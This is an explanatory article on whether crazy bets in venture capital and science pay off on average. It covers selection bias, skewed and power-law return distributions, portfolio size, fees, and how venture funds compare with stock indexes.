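# Do crazy bets pay off on average? Success rates and returns of high-risk research and venture investments

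## What is a crazy bet, and what does it mean for one to pay off on average?

A crazy bet is a project that most informed people expect to fail and that someone pays for anyway. Venture capital firms, which buy shares in young companies with money they raise from pension funds and other investors, make many such bets. So do the government agencies and foundations that pay for scientific research. The bets pay off on average if the gains from the few that succeed exceed the cost of all of them, failures included. It is hard to tell whether they do, mostly because successes are much easier to find than failures.

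Google is a familiar example. In June 1999 the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital paid $12.5 million for a stake in the company, and a second firm, Kleiner Perkins Caufield & Byers, paid the same. Google was less than a year old and was entering a search market dominated by Yahoo and AltaVista. When Sequoia sold its stake in 2005, it was worth over $4 billion, or 320 times what the firm had paid (Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2014, *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation*). David Cowan, a partner at Bessemer Venture Partners, passed up a chance to meet the founders, who were renting a garage from a friend of his. When she suggested an introduction, he asked how he could leave her house without going near the garage. Cowan told the story to the radio host Kai Ryssdal (2006, *The anti-portfolio*) and explained that in 1999 the world did not seem to need another search engine.

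However, Google never pitched to Bessemer, so Cowan did not study the company and reject it. Google had also tested its idea before Sequoia invested. It reports in its corporate history that it was already answering more than 500,000 queries a day by February 1999.

The bigger problem is that people tell this story because Google succeeded. Michael Moritz, the Sequoia partner who joined Google's board, was then also a director of Yahoo, eToys, PlanetRx and Webvan, according to the funding announcement (Gilbane, 1999). *PlanetRx Exits the Retail Trade* (Cox, 2001) reports that PlanetRx gave up its online pharmacy in early 2001. Webvan, an online grocer that Sequoia had also backed, spent more than $1.2 billion in two years and went bankrupt, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *What Webvan Could Have Learned from Tesco*. The toy seller eToys went bankrupt too. These failures don't show how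 much Sequoia lost, because an investor can profit from a company that later fails. eToys was once worth about $10 billion on the stock market, according to Internet News' *eToys Files Chapter 11*, and an early shareholder who sold near the top would have done very well. We can only calculate an average if we know how much money went into every investment and how much came out.

### Which bets to count

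Selection bias is the error that arises when the cases one can observe differ from those one cannot. In *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management*, the organisational researcher Jerker Denrell argues that it can make risky practices look beneficial among surviving firms even if they have no relation to performance among all firms. Suppose 100 firms gamble and 100 play safe. Half of the gamblers double in value and half go bankrupt, while the cautious firms stay as they were. The average return is zero in both groups, but anyone who looks only at firms still in business sees 50 gamblers that doubled and 100 cautious firms that gained nothing. The same bias affects beliefs about persistence. Denrell told Krakovsky (2004) that when he heard a seminar speaker praise serial entrepreneurs for persisting in the face of scepticism, he thought that failing spectacularly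 requires the same trait.

Bessemer's "anti-portfolio", its published list of companies it passed on, is also a selected sample. It includes rejected companies that became famous and omits the ones Bessemer was right to reject. Franzoni and Stephan (2021) point out in *Uncertainty and Risk-Taking in Science* that many failed attempts in science go unpublished, so past experience is often a poor guide to the odds.

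The remedy is to start from a reference class, the set of past cases to which a new proposal is compared, and to include every case in it whatever its outcome. The share of those cases that had a given outcome is the base rate. For Google in 1999, the class might be all American startups that had just raised venture capital, all search engines, or all companies founded by Stanford students. Each would give a different base rate, and the data can't show which class is right. Narrowing the class makes its cases more similar to the proposal, but can leave so few that one success or failure changes the base rate substantially.

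### The arithmetic of rare success

Whether a bet is worth making depends on the size of the gain as well as the base rate of success. The expected payoff combines the two by multiplying each possible payoff by its probability and adding up the results. Kerr and colleagues give the example of a project that costs $110 and has a 1% chance of being worth $10,000 and a 99% chance of being worth nothing. The expected payoff is 0.01 × $10,000 = $100, so the project loses $10 on average. The project would break even at a 1.1% chance of success, and at 2% the expected payoff would be $200, for an average gain of $90.

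This makes a single long shot hard to judge, since few people can tell a 1% chance from a 2% chance. Often nobody knows the odds at all. In 1921, the economist Frank Knight distinguished situations with measurable probabilities, such as a spin of a roulette wheel, from situations without them, and Kerr and colleagues place new ventures in the second group. We can still measure how a large group of past bets turned out, using only records of what was invested and what came back, but future bets may turn out differently.

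Investors usually express the result as a multiple, which is money returned divided by money invested. A multiple of 1x is break-even, and Sequoia's multiple on Google was 320x. Multiples don't account for how long the money takes to come back. Doubling money over ten years is a gain of only about 7% a year, but it gives the same 2x multiple as doubling it in one year.

An invented example shows how most bets can fail while the average stays positive. An investor makes 100 bets of $1 million each, with these results:

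| Number of bets | Multiple on each | Total returned |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 0x | $0 |
| 15 | 1x | $15 million |
| 10 | 3x | $30 million |
| 4 | 10x | $40 million |
| 1 | 60x | $60 million |
| **100** | **1.45x on average** | **$145 million** |

Seventy bets lose everything and another fifteen only return their cost, yet the investor ends up $45 million ahead. The middle case is a total loss. This is a skewed distribution, one in which a few very large values pull the average far above the middle case. (Real venture returns are also skewed, though the numbers here are made up.)

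Without the best bet, the remaining 99 cost $99 million and return $85 million, an average of about 0.86x, so a profit of 45% becomes a loss of 14%. The investor makes 100 such bets to catch the rare large winner, so this dependence on one bet is not an argument against the strategy. But if the best bet had returned 15x instead of 60x, which most people would still call a great success, the investor would only have broken even.

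Someone who could afford only ten of these 100 bets, chosen at random, would have a 90% chance of missing the big winner and would then probably lose money, although the expected multiple is still 1.45x. The average is also easy to overstate. If 40 of the 70 worthless companies were missing from the records, a researcher would find 60 bets returning $145 million and report an average of 2.4x.

None of this is a reason to think that unlikely projects have large payoffs. In financial markets, riskier assets do tend somewhat toward larger payoffs, because investors pay less for them. Science has no such prices, and Franzoni and Stephan conclude that risk and reward need not go together there. A research project can be very unlikely to work and also matter little if it does.

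### Unlikely, new, disputed or unpopular

When people call an idea crazy, they may mean that it will probably fail, that it is new, that experts disagree about it, or that hardly anyone likes it. These properties often occur together, but a project can have any of them without the others, and evidence about one is weak evidence about the rest.

Novelty is how far a project combines ideas or methods that nobody has combined before. Researchers often use it as a stand-in for risk because it is easier to measure. One common method is to look for papers whose references no earlier paper had cited together, as *Encouraging high-risk high-reward research at NIH* (Stephan and Franzoni, 2023) describes. But a novel project isn't always risky. For example, applying a standard statistical test to another field's data may be quite new, yet it is nearly certain to produce a result. *Does Peer Review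 Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* (Azoulay and Greenblatt, 2025) distinguishes the two and finds that, among American medical research grants, novelty and risk were associated with opposite outcomes when scientists applied for renewal.

Franzoni and Stephan use the case of the immunologist James Allison to show that persisting with an approach, rather than changing direction, can be the risky choice. Allison had spent most of his career trying to treat cancer by blocking CTLA-4, a molecule that restrains the immune system. By the mid-2000s other immune therapies had disappointed or had caused serious side effects, clinicians were sceptical, and drug companies had lost interest. Allison carried on with a small biotechnology firm. The resulting drug won American approval in 2011, and he shared a Nobel Prize in 2018. One of the four measures of risk that Azoulay and Greenblatt use is how far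 scientists move away from their earlier work, which would make Allison look cautious despite the risk he took.

Experts disagree more when their judgements are more spread out, whatever the average. Suppose ten reviewers score a proposal from 1 to 9. If all ten give it a 5, the average is 5 and the variance, a standard measure of spread, is zero. If five give it a 1 and five give it a 9, the average is still 5 but the variance is 16. A funder that ranks proposals only by average score would treat the two alike. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023), in *Choose Your Moments*, tested whether scientists would do the same. They showed active biomedical researchers real project summaries with randomly assigned scores and asked which projects deserved funding. The researchers preferred more spread, and would accept an average 0.1 points worse in exchange for one extra unit of variance. The experiment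 measured what scientists want to fund, but did not follow any projects to see whether the disputed ones did better. Experts can also agree completely that a project is a long shot, for instance if all of them put a drug's chances at 5%.

An idea can also be unpopular without being technically risky. Ignaz Semmelweis was a nineteenth-century physician who urged doctors to wash their hands. As Azoulay and Greenblatt note, his proposal carried little technical risk, but it put his career at risk because his observations contradicted established medical opinion.

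The Human Genome Project, the publicly funded effort to read the complete sequence of human DNA, shows that most of these properties can occur separately. According to Franzoni and Stephan, when the project formally began in 1990, existing techniques guaranteed that it would eventually succeed, and the open question was whether it would take the planned 15 years. It was important, likely to work and widely disliked. Utz's *The Human Genome Project is simply a bad idea* describes a campaign that year in which 55 people from 33 academic institutions wrote to the acting director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to oppose the project. They all objected to the cost, which planners put at $3 billion. One professor also complained that most of the sequencing work would "not be creative or innovative".

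Whether a project counts as "likely to work" depends on when it is judged, though, and perhaps also on hindsight. In the mid-1980s the Nobel laureate David Baltimore estimated that sequencing the genome would take 100 years. According to *Notes from a Revolution*, in Issues in Science and Technology, that would have been about right if the technology of 1985 had stayed as it was. A supporter at that time was betting on faster machines. These arrived, and the project finished in 2003, two years early.

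### Whose payoff

The genome project also shows why it matters who receives the gains. Researchers around the world got its data for free and used them to develop drugs and technologies. A private company that had spent $3 billion and then given the results away would have lost nearly all of that money. The private return is the gain to whoever pays for a project, and the social return is the gain to everyone, including the payer. Basic research tends to have a much higher social return than private return because others can use a discovery without paying for it. This is the usual argument for government funding, and Carson and colleagues repeat it.

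Failures can have a social return too. An experiment that does not work may steer other scientists away from a dead end, although Azoulay and Greenblatt caution that the people who paid for it may struggle to capture that value. The private return can also be larger than the social one, as when a startup makes its investors rich mainly by taking customers from rivals that served them nearly as well. The same set of crazy bets can therefore pay off for society but not for investors, or the reverse.

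### Two meanings of "success rate"

Most official research "success rates" measure something other than how often research succeeds. NIH (2023) defines its success rate as the percentage of reviewed grant applications that receive funding. The rate for its research project grants was 21.3% in fiscal year 2023, 18.5% in 2024 and 13.0% in 2025, according to NIH's *Fiscal Year 2025 By the Numbers* (2026). It fell because applications rose from 51,883 to 62,592 while new and renewed awards fell from 11,052 to 8,161, not because research got worse.

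The confusion does most harm with programmes for high-risk research. Stephan and Franzoni report that NIH's Pioneer Award, which exists to support such work, has a success rate of about 5%. This means that NIH turns down about 19 of every 20 applications, but readers could easily mistake the 5% for the share of pioneering projects that work.

A success rate usually means the share of funded projects that achieved something, so measuring it requires a judgement about what counts and when to count it. IceCube, a detector in the Antarctic ice for particles called neutrinos, grew out of a $50,000 exploratory grant in 1988. The team expected clear ice at a depth of around 500 metres but was wrong by about 1,000 metres, so an early instrument sat in ice too full of bubbles for its purpose. An evaluator who judged the project at that point might well have recorded a failure. The physicists then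 realised that the misplaced instrument was a very sensitive detector of exploding stars. In 2018 scientists at the finished observatory reported that they had traced a neutrino to a blazar, a type of distant galaxy, which Franzoni and Stephan describe as an exceptionally valuable finding.

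## How often do venture investments succeed, and how much do the winners return?

Depending on the data, 55% to 65% of venture investments lose money, while the best 6% to 8% provide at least half of all the money returned. These figures leave out the fees venture firms charge their investors, and they depend on what researchers assume about companies whose final value nobody recorded.

### Outcomes deal by deal

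Kerr and colleagues studied all American startups in a commercial database that received their first early-stage venture funding between 1985 and 2009. About 55% of the startups ultimately returned less than the total venture firms had invested in them. Only 6% returned more than five times that total, but they produced about half of the gross proceeds.

The database had no final value for many of the companies. Kerr and colleagues assumed that companies sold for an undisclosed price returned 1.5 times cost, and that companies still listed as private but with no new funding for three years returned 0.25 times cost. Both values are generous, since the researchers believed that most of the undisclosed sales were fire sales and that most of the companies without new funding were bankrupt. The true share of losing deals may therefore be above 55%.

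Two smaller samples in the same paper show more losses. In data that the business scholar William Sahlman gathered from eleven early-stage venture firms, 64% of deals lost money, while 8% returned over 5x and generated about 60% of the proceeds. One large firm with an excellent record lost money on 62% of its investments and made more than 5x on 10%.

*Venture Outcomes are Even More Skewed Than You Think* (Levine 2014), by the venture capitalist Seth Levine, reports a larger set of figures from Correlation Ventures, a firm that uses an algorithm to choose its investments. Of more than 21,000 financings up to 2013, 65% returned less than the amount invested, 10% returned at least 5 times that amount and 4% returned at least 10 times. These results are much worse than what investors often describe as a successful portfolio, in which one-third of investments fail, one-third return the money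 invested and one-third do well. A financing is one round of investment, so a company that raised money four times is counted four times.

Horsley Bridge, which invests in venture funds, has records of more than 7,000 deals from 1985 to 2014 (Koh and Othman, 2020, *How Portfolio Size Affects Early-Stage Venture Returns*). About 6% of the deals returned at least 10 times the money invested, and they made up about 60% of total returns. These winners received only 4.5% of the dollars invested (Dixon, 2015, *Performance Data and the ‘Babe Ruth’ Effect in Venture Capital*). If "returns" means all the money paid back, a dollar invested in the winners brought back, on average, about 32 times as much as a dollar invested in the other deals. Horsley Bridge chose the funds it invested in, so its results are probably better than average.

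| Data | Deals that lost money | Big winners | Big winners' share of proceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| US startups first funded 1985–2009 | 55% | 6% above 5x | about 50% |
| Sahlman's eleven firms | 64% | 8% above 5x | about 60% |
| One large venture firm | 62% | 10% above 5x | – |
| Correlation Ventures, to 2013 | 65% | 4% at 10x or more | – |
| Horsley Bridge, 1985–2014 | – | 6% at 10x or more | about 60% |

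Dixon, who works at the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, also compares good funds with great ones. The big winners returned around 20x in good funds and almost 70x in great funds. The great funds also lost money on a larger share of their deals, and Dixon concludes that the best investors "swing hard". But he ranks the funds by how well they did, which can lead to the error Denrell described. His comparison doesn't show how many funds took the same risks and did badly.

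Although a few deals provide most of the money, Scott Shane argues in CFA Institute's *Three Levers That Drive VC Returns* (2026) that investors should work on price and on avoiding failures rather than focus on finding more big winners. Shane is an entrepreneurship researcher who also manages a fund for very young startups. He imagines 100 investments of $1 million each, of which 60 return nothing, 25 return 1.8x, ten return 5x, four return 18x and one returns 50x. (These add up to $217 million, although the article gives $260 million.) Paying 10% less for every deal would buy about 11% more of each company and raise the proceeds by the same percentage. A 10% better chance of finding the 50x company would add $5 million, or about 2%.

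The arithmetic on price is right if founders accept the lower offers. The case for avoiding failures is weaker. Turning six of the 60 failures into 1.8x deals would add $10.8 million, while increasing the number of 18x and 50x deals by 10% would add as much as $12.2 million. In this example, avoiding failures adds more than finding winners only if just the best deal counts as a winner.

### More recent deals

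All of these figures describe deals more than ten years old. Startups can take a decade or longer to produce a final result, so for newer deals researchers mostly use prices from later funding rounds. A startup's first substantial outside investment is usually its seed round, and the next large one is its Series A.

AngelList, a platform through which investors back startups, has some of the best recent records because it registers deals when they happen. *Are “Consensus” Seed Rounds Better?* (Othman, 2025), by a consulting researcher there, examined more than 6,000 first rounds from 2015 to 2021. As of November 2025, 42.2% of the most expensive tenth of deals were valued at least 10% above what investors had paid, compared with 29.4% of the cheapest tenth. At some point, 54.9% of the most expensive deals had raised money at a price at least that much higher, so roughly one in eight had gained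 value on paper and then lost it. The price investors paid had no clear relation to the chance of a deal returning 10 times the investment.

The data company PitchBook had reported a much larger advantage for expensive rounds, with more than 50% going on to a Series A, compared with less than 30% of other deals. Othman attributes the difference to selection bias, because PitchBook often adds an early round to its database only after the company becomes well known.

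The share of seed-funded companies that raise a Series A within two years has fallen. Carta's *Most Seed Startups Never Reach Series A Data Shows* covers 12,249 seed rounds from 2018 to the third quarter of 2025. Of the companies that raised seed money in late 2019, 32.6% had reached a Series A within two years, while no group since the third quarter of 2021 has reached 30%. More companies may be failing, but some may also be growing without new investors, and neither figure measures investors' returns.

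### Estimating the returns nobody sees

Investors learn what a private company is worth only when it raises more money, when another company buys it, or when it goes public by selling shares on the stock market. All three are more likely after the company has done well, which inflates the apparent returns. *The risk and return of venture capital* (Cochrane, 2005) measured by how much. Among venture investments that ended with the company going public or being bought, the average gain was 698%, a return of about 8 times the money invested.

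Cochrane gives an extreme example of the problem. If every startup went public as soon as its value had grown tenfold, every recorded investment would show a 10x multiple, whether startups in general did well or badly. The multiples would depend only on when companies go public, so they couldn't be used to estimate how the average startup performs.

The timing of public offerings still helps estimate the returns of companies that haven't gone public. If 10% of startups grow at least tenfold within a year, the top 10% of one-year returns start at 10x. The share that has grown tenfold by later dates can separate the typical growth rate from the spread around it, because growth accumulates in proportion to time while random spread increases only with the square root of time.

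This is easiest with log returns. A log return is the natural logarithm of the multiple, so doubling counts as +0.69 and halving as −0.69, and the two cancel. Suppose that log returns follow a bell curve and, to use invented percentages, that 10% of startups are worth at least ten times their cost after one year and 20% after two. These figures fit only if the average log return is about 0.15 a year, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of about 1.68. If the two-year share were 25% instead, the average would have to be about 0.47 and the standard deviation about 1.43. Researchers can therefore use the timing of successes to estimate the returns of companies that have no price yet.

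Real startups don't all go public at the same multiple, so Cochrane used a more flexible model. Each investment starts at $1, and its value changes by a random percentage every three months. After each change, the company may raise money or find a buyer, with a probability that rises with its value, or it may close, which is more likely if its value is low. Cochrane chose the growth rate, spread and probabilities that made the recorded histories most likely, including those of companies that had closed or were still private.

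The companies in his data left slowly, at a roughly constant rate each year relative to the number remaining. Nearly all of them would have gone public within a few years if their average log return had been very high, or closed if it had been very low. The slow pace means that the average log return was small, and log returns must have varied widely for some companies to succeed and others to fail.

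After the correction, the average return fell from 698% to 59%, and the average log return fell from 108% to 15%. Part of this drop comes from the change in time period rather than from bias, because the raw figures cover the whole time from investment to exit, while the corrected ones are annual. The estimates changed little when Cochrane left out data after 1997 to exclude the internet boom, or when he treated every company still private in June 2000 as worthless.

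### How variance raises the average

The same investments can have an average return of 59% and an average log return of 15%, because an investor can lose at most the whole stake but gains have no limit. Suppose one investment has a log return of +1 and another −1. Their multiples are 2.72x and 0.37x, which average to 1.54x although the log returns average to zero. With log returns of +2 and −2, the multiples are 7.39x and 0.14x, and the average is 3.76x.

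The same thing happens across a whole distribution. If log returns follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the multiples follow what statisticians call a lognormal distribution. The middle multiple is exp(μ), where exp(x) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x, and the average multiple is

exp(μ + σ²/2).

In Cochrane's example, log returns have a mean (μ) of 0 and a standard deviation (σ) of 1. Half of the investments lose money and the median investment breaks even, yet the average return is exp(0.5) = 1.65x, a gain of 65%. With μ = 0.15, a σ of about 0.8 is enough for an average gain of about 60%.

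This formula also fits the Correlation Ventures figures quite well. The lognormal distribution that puts 65% of deals below 1x and 4% at 10x or more has μ = −0.65 and σ = 1.69. Its median deal returns 0.52x, but its average is about 2.2x. It puts 9% of deals at 5x or more, close to the 10% Correlation reported. Levine calculated that a $100 million fund with 20 investments would get back $206 million, or 2.06x before fees, if its results matched Correlation's averages. Almost half of that would come from the 4% of deals that returned 10x or more.

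The average return rises with σ only if μ stays the same, and μ falls when investors bid up the price of risky companies, so high variance alone isn't a reason to invest. Cochrane found similarly high and volatile returns among the smallest companies on the Nasdaq stock exchange, so such returns aren't unique to venture capital.

### Lognormal or power law?

A lognormal distribution has very large winners, but at the top they become rare faster than in a power law. In a power law, each time the return multiple doubles, the share of deals above it falls by the same factor, which depends on the exponent. With an exponent of 2.3, that factor is about 2.5.

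The exponent of the power law determines whether the average return is finite. With an exponent of 2.3, deals that return between 20x and 40x are about 2.5 times rarer than deals that return between 10x and 20x but pay twice as much, so as a group they add only about 80% as much to the average. Each later group adds less than the one before, so the total approaches a limit. If the power law starts at 1x, the average winner returns 4.3x. With an exponent of exactly 2, each group is half as common as the one before and pays twice as much, so every group adds the same amount and the total grows without limit. With an exponent below 2, each group adds more than the one before.

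The average return on real investments can't be infinite. A stake bought when a company was worth $10 million cannot grow ten million times, because the company would have to be worth $100 trillion. But the exponent still affects the average within the possible range. With an exponent of 2.3, winners up to 100x contribute 3.2x to the average winner's multiple, and winners up to 10,000x contribute 4.1x. With an exponent of 1.9, those contributions are 5.3x and 13.6x, so most of the average comes from winners above 100x, which hardly any investor will ever see.

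Researchers disagree about which distribution best describes venture returns. Cochrane considers the lognormal a good description. Othman (2020), in *What AngelList Data Says About Power-Law Returns In Venture Capital*, rejects it after examining 1,808 AngelList investments made before companies' Series C, typically their third large round after the seed. The lognormal curve fitted the profitable deals well up to about 10x but fell too fast beyond that, and Othman considered the best result, a return of over 100x, virtually impossible under it. A power law with an exponent of about 2.3 fitted better.

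Part of this evidence is weak because many of the returns were only on paper and the sample left out unsold companies whose price had not changed, which could introduce the kind of bias Cochrane corrected. The conclusion about the 100x deal also depends on the width of the lognormal curve. With the curve that matches Correlation's figures, about one deal in 1,100 returns 100x or more, so a sample of 1,808 should contain one or two.

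The table compares that lognormal with two power laws. All three have 4% of deals, or 1 in 25, at 10x or more.

| Distribution | 50x or more | 1,000x or more |
|---|---|---|
| Lognormal | 1 in 290 | 1 in 270,000 |
| Power law, exponent 2.3 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Power law, exponent 1.9 | 1 in 110 | 1 in 1,600 |

Among 1,808 deals, the lognormal would produce about six returns of 50x or more, and the power law with exponent 2.3 would produce about nine. That difference could easily be due to chance. The distributions differ most at multiples so rare that even very large samples contain only a handful of them.

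The choice can still change a forecast a lot. AngelList has estimated that about 2.5% of its seed investments become "unicorns", companies worth at least $1 billion. It found that 48% had gained value and calculated that 5.1% of those would return the 27.5x needed to reach $1 billion. A power law starting at 1x gives 5.1% if its exponent is about 1.9. With Othman's exponent of 2.3, that share falls to 1.3% and the unicorn rate to about 0.6%. In Othman's data, only 1% of profitable investments had reached even 22x, although many were young and might still grow.

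### How many deals does a portfolio need?

An investor who depends on rare winners needs enough deals to have a reasonable chance of owning one. If deals are independent and each has probability p of a given result, the chance that at least one of n deals has that result is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. One example is a result with a probability of 0.4%, or 1 in 250, which is between the first two estimates for a 50x return in the table above.

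| Number of deals | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|
| 20 | 7.7% |
| 100 | 33.0% |
| 500 | 86.5% |

A fund needs 173 deals to have an even chance of owning at least one company of this kind, and 575 to have a 90% chance. Few funds make that many investments, so most will never own one, even if they choose as well as everyone else. Smaller wins are more likely. If each deal has a 4% chance of returning 10x or more, a fund with 20 deals has a 56% chance of at least one such return. Levine calculated that his fund of 20 deals would have failed to return its investors' capital after fees without deals like these, and by this formula 44% of funds that size would have none.

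Startups tend to rise and fall together, following the stock market and enthusiasm for their industry, so real deals aren't independent. Five hundred investments made in one boom year are therefore less safe than the formula implies.

Othman tested the effect of portfolio size by drawing random sets of ten deals from the 1,808. Before fees, investing equally in all 1,808 deals beat 66% of these small portfolios. The small portfolios earned as much on average as the whole pool, but most of them missed the huge winners.

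### Should investors back every credible seed deal?

AngelList once made the stronger claim that buying more deals raises the expected return. *Startup Growth and Venture Returns* (Othman, December 2019) advised seed investors to put money into every credible deal, much as an index fund buys every share in a market. The advice rested on a model of startup growth fitted to AngelList's data, in which the returns on winning seed deals followed a power law with an exponent below 2. Under such a power law, the average return has no limit, and anyone who picks deals selectively will eventually miss a winner so large that an investor who bought everything comes out ahead. In ten-year simulations, fewer than 10% of investors beat the index, even with some skill at choosing deals.

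Othman said in *Venture Returns With Abe Othman of AngelList* (Kauffman Fellows, 2019) that this would hold whether 10% or 90% of the deals in the pool lost money. That is true only if the average has no limit. With an exponent of 2.3, winners return 4.3x on average. If losing deals return nothing, an index then loses money when fewer than about 23% of its deals are winners.

Evidence from actual portfolios is mixed. Koh and Othman examined 10,665 investors on AngelList and found that those with more than five investments had a median return of 9.1% a year after fees, compared with 0.0% for those with five or fewer. Almost 90% of investors with at least 90 investments had gains, mostly unrealized, compared with less than half of those with three or fewer. The median would rise with the number of investments under any skewed distribution, but the mean annual return also rose, by about 0.07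 percentage points for each additional company. The researchers took this as evidence for a power-law exponent below 2, though they acknowledged that the mean may have risen because better investors make more investments.

Two months later, Othman published the estimate of 2.3, which implies a finite average. The two results may be compatible. Othman had told Kauffman Fellows that the exponent falls below 2 only for seed deals, and only after a little over five years, whereas the 2020 sample included later rounds and deals only a year old. Still, the claim that more deals raise the expected return depends on the exponent being below 2, and AngelList's own estimates fall on both sides of that value.

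Even if the exponent is below 2, an investor has to know which deals are credible. Othman conceded in the same interview that the 2019 report had effectively defined them as seed deals on AngelList that had already won, which doesn't help an investor identify credible deals in the future. There may also be little evidence to judge, since a seed company may be two people with a slide deck and six months of part-time work.

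An index would also have trouble buying enough of the best companies. *The Truth About Check Sizing* (Othman, 2025) studied more than 15,000 seed investments and found the highest average multiples where fund managers had invested less than half their usual amount. The managers said they usually invested so little because other investors had crowded them out, not because they had doubts about the company. A fund that tried to buy everything would get small shares of the most popular companies and as much as it wanted of those that others had rejected.

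By December 2025 Othman had limited the original advice. He wrote that from the best seed startups to the worst, prices fall but prospects fall faster, and at some point the winners' returns no longer follow a power law with an exponent below 2. Beyond that point, he no longer thought it defensible to index broadly in the hope of a higher average. On 18 September 2026 AngelList published another of his articles, *The Impossibility of “Indexing” Seed*.

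AngelList had a financial interest in the original claim. It takes a share of the profits on deals made through its platform, typically 20%, and it was already selling the Access Fund, a broad portfolio of startups with a usual minimum investment of $125,000. It had also asked American regulators to let ordinary savers invest in seed indexes. Othman founded a firm that uses data to invest in startups and funds on AngelList, according to Wellfound's *Strawberry Tree Management Company*. In their paper, Koh and Othman reported that investors in the Access Fund did better than others on the platform, but a committee of well-known investors chose what that fund bought, so its results don't show how buying every credible deal would perform.

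## After fees and failures, do investors, founders and inventors come out ahead?

Investors in American venture funds have made money as a group, but over most periods they would have done as well or better in the technology-heavy Nasdaq index. Most founders who raise venture capital get nothing when they leave their company, and most independent inventors lose money, although the average payoff is positive in both groups.

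### What fees take

Deal multiples overstate what investors receive because the venture firm takes its share first. It often charges 2% a year of the money investors have committed, plus 20% of the profits, known as carried interest.

Suppose investors commit $100 million to a fund that charges 2% a year for ten years. Fees take $20 million and leave $80 million for startups. If the startups return 2.06x, the average Levine calculated from Correlation Ventures' data, the fund gets back $165 million. The venture firm keeps $13 million of the $65 million profit, and the investors receive $152 million, or 1.52x what they paid in. If their money was in the fund for seven years on average, they earned about 6% a year, which shares have often beaten.

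### How to compare a fund with the stock market

The public market equivalent compares a fund's returns with what the same cash flows would have earned in a stock index. In the invented example below, an investor pays $200 million into a fund in two instalments and receives $400 million in two payouts.

| Year | Cash flow | Index level | Value in year 10 if invested in the index |
|---|---|---|---|
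| 0 | pays in $100 million | 100 | $250 million |
| 3 | pays in $100 million | 125 | $200 million |
| 7 | receives $150 million | 200 | $187.5 million |
| 10 | receives $250 million | 250 | $250 million |

If the investor had put the two instalments into the index instead, they would have grown to $450 million by year 10. The fund's payouts are worth $437.5 million by then, assuming that the investor puts the first one into the index. The ratio of the payouts' value to the index investment's value is 437.5 / 450 = 0.97. A ratio below 1 means that the fund did worse than the index, so this fund slightly trailed the market even though it doubled its investors' money.

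The result depends on the index. If the index rose from 100 to 120 by year 3, 150 by year 7 and 180 by year 10, the same fund would score 1.30.

Cambridge Associates, an investment consultancy that collects funds' financial statements, uses a modified version that gives an annual return instead of a ratio. Its imaginary investor buys index shares whenever the fund calls for money. When the fund pays out 30% of its value, for example, the investor sells 30% of the index shares. In some simpler methods, the investor sells shares worth the same number of dollars as the payout, so a very successful fund can leave the investor with a negative number of shares.

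### Did venture funds beat the market?

Whether investors in venture funds come out ahead depends on when the funds started. Harris, Jenkinson and Kaplan (2014), in *Private Equity Performance*, studied nearly 1,400 American buyout and venture funds. Venture funds from the 1990s beat public shares, while those from the 2000s did worse. The pattern held when the researchers used a different share index for comparison or adjusted for risk.

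Cambridge Associates' *Index and Selected Benchmark Statistics* (2026) gives more recent figures for 2,836 American venture funds. Cambridge pools the cash flows of all the funds and calculates returns as if they were one large fund. The table shows annual returns after fees for periods ending on 31 March 2026, next to what the same cash flows would have earned in three indexes.

| Period | Venture funds | Russell 2000 | World shares | Nasdaq |
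|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 26.1% | 25.4% | 20.2% | 25.4% |
| 3 years | 11.0% | 13.0% | 16.9% | 21.5% |
| 5 years | 7.4% | 4.8% | 10.6% | 11.6% |
| 10 years | 16.0% | 9.9% | 12.0% | 17.2% |
| 15 years | 15.6% | 9.1% | 10.1% | 15.8% |
| 20 years | 13.0% | 7.9% | 8.7% | 13.0% |
| 25 years | 9.0% | 9.0% | 8.9% | 12.1% |

Sample, Carneal and Slotsky (2026), in *US Private Equity & Venture Capital Benchmark Commentary*, report that venture funds returned 14.9% a year over the ten years to the end of 2025, while the same money in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, would have returned 15.0%. Over ten years, venture funds beat the Russell 2000, an index of smaller American companies, by about six percentage points a year and trailed the Nasdaq by about one. Over 20 years, they returned 12.9% a year, compared with 11.3% for the S&P 500.

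No index is a perfect match for venture funds. Technology companies make up about half of both the funds' holdings and the Nasdaq, but only about 15% of the Russell 2000. Venture funds can therefore beat the Russell just because technology shares rose, and anyone could have bought those shares. The Nasdaq is a closer match on technology, but it is dominated by giant companies that are nothing like startups. For a pension fund that would otherwise hold a broad mix of investments, the S&P 500 or world shares may be the fairest comparison.

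Measured returns also depend on the period chosen. The five-year return on venture funds fell from 10.2% a year at the end of 2025 to 7.4% in March 2026, even though the funds gained 5.6% in those three months. It fell because the five-year window no longer included the boom of early 2021.

These comparisons also leave out differences in risk. Brown, Lundblad and Volckmann (2025) studied 7,816 private funds of all kinds that started between 1988 and 2019. According to Swedroe's *What Do We Actually Know About Private Fund Performance?* (2026), they estimated that North American venture funds have a beta between 1.45 and 2.33. Beta measures how strongly an investment moves with the market. With a beta of 1.45, a 10% rise or fall in shares tends to come with a 14.5% gain or loss.

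An investor can get similar market exposure by borrowing money to buy an index fund, so a fund with a high beta has to earn more to be worth its fees. If shares earn 5 percentage points a year more than safe bonds, venture funds with those betas should earn about 7 to 12 points more than bonds. After this adjustment, the extra return of North American venture funds was close to zero, and in many versions of the calculation it was zero or negative. A few very successful funds from the internet boom had made the unadjusted record look better. Venture funds elsewhere did beat the market after the adjustment, so the weak result may be specific to North America.

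### The middle fund

Pooled returns weight each fund by its size, so they mostly reflect the results of large funds. In the first three quarters of 2026, funds of $500 million or more made up 6% of the American venture funds that finished raising money but took in 78% of the capital (Terrats 2026, *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?*). For an investor who picks one fund at random, the median return, that of the middle fund, is a better guide.

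Median venture returns are worse. Axios' *Pro Rata* (2026) found, using Cambridge Associates data up to the third quarter of 2025, that public shares had beaten median venture performance over 1, 3, 5, 10 and 25 years. Venture beat the S&P 500 over 15 and 20 years, but by less than one percentage point a year, which is little compensation for money that investors can't withdraw for a decade. American venture did better than venture worldwide but trailed the Nasdaq over every period.

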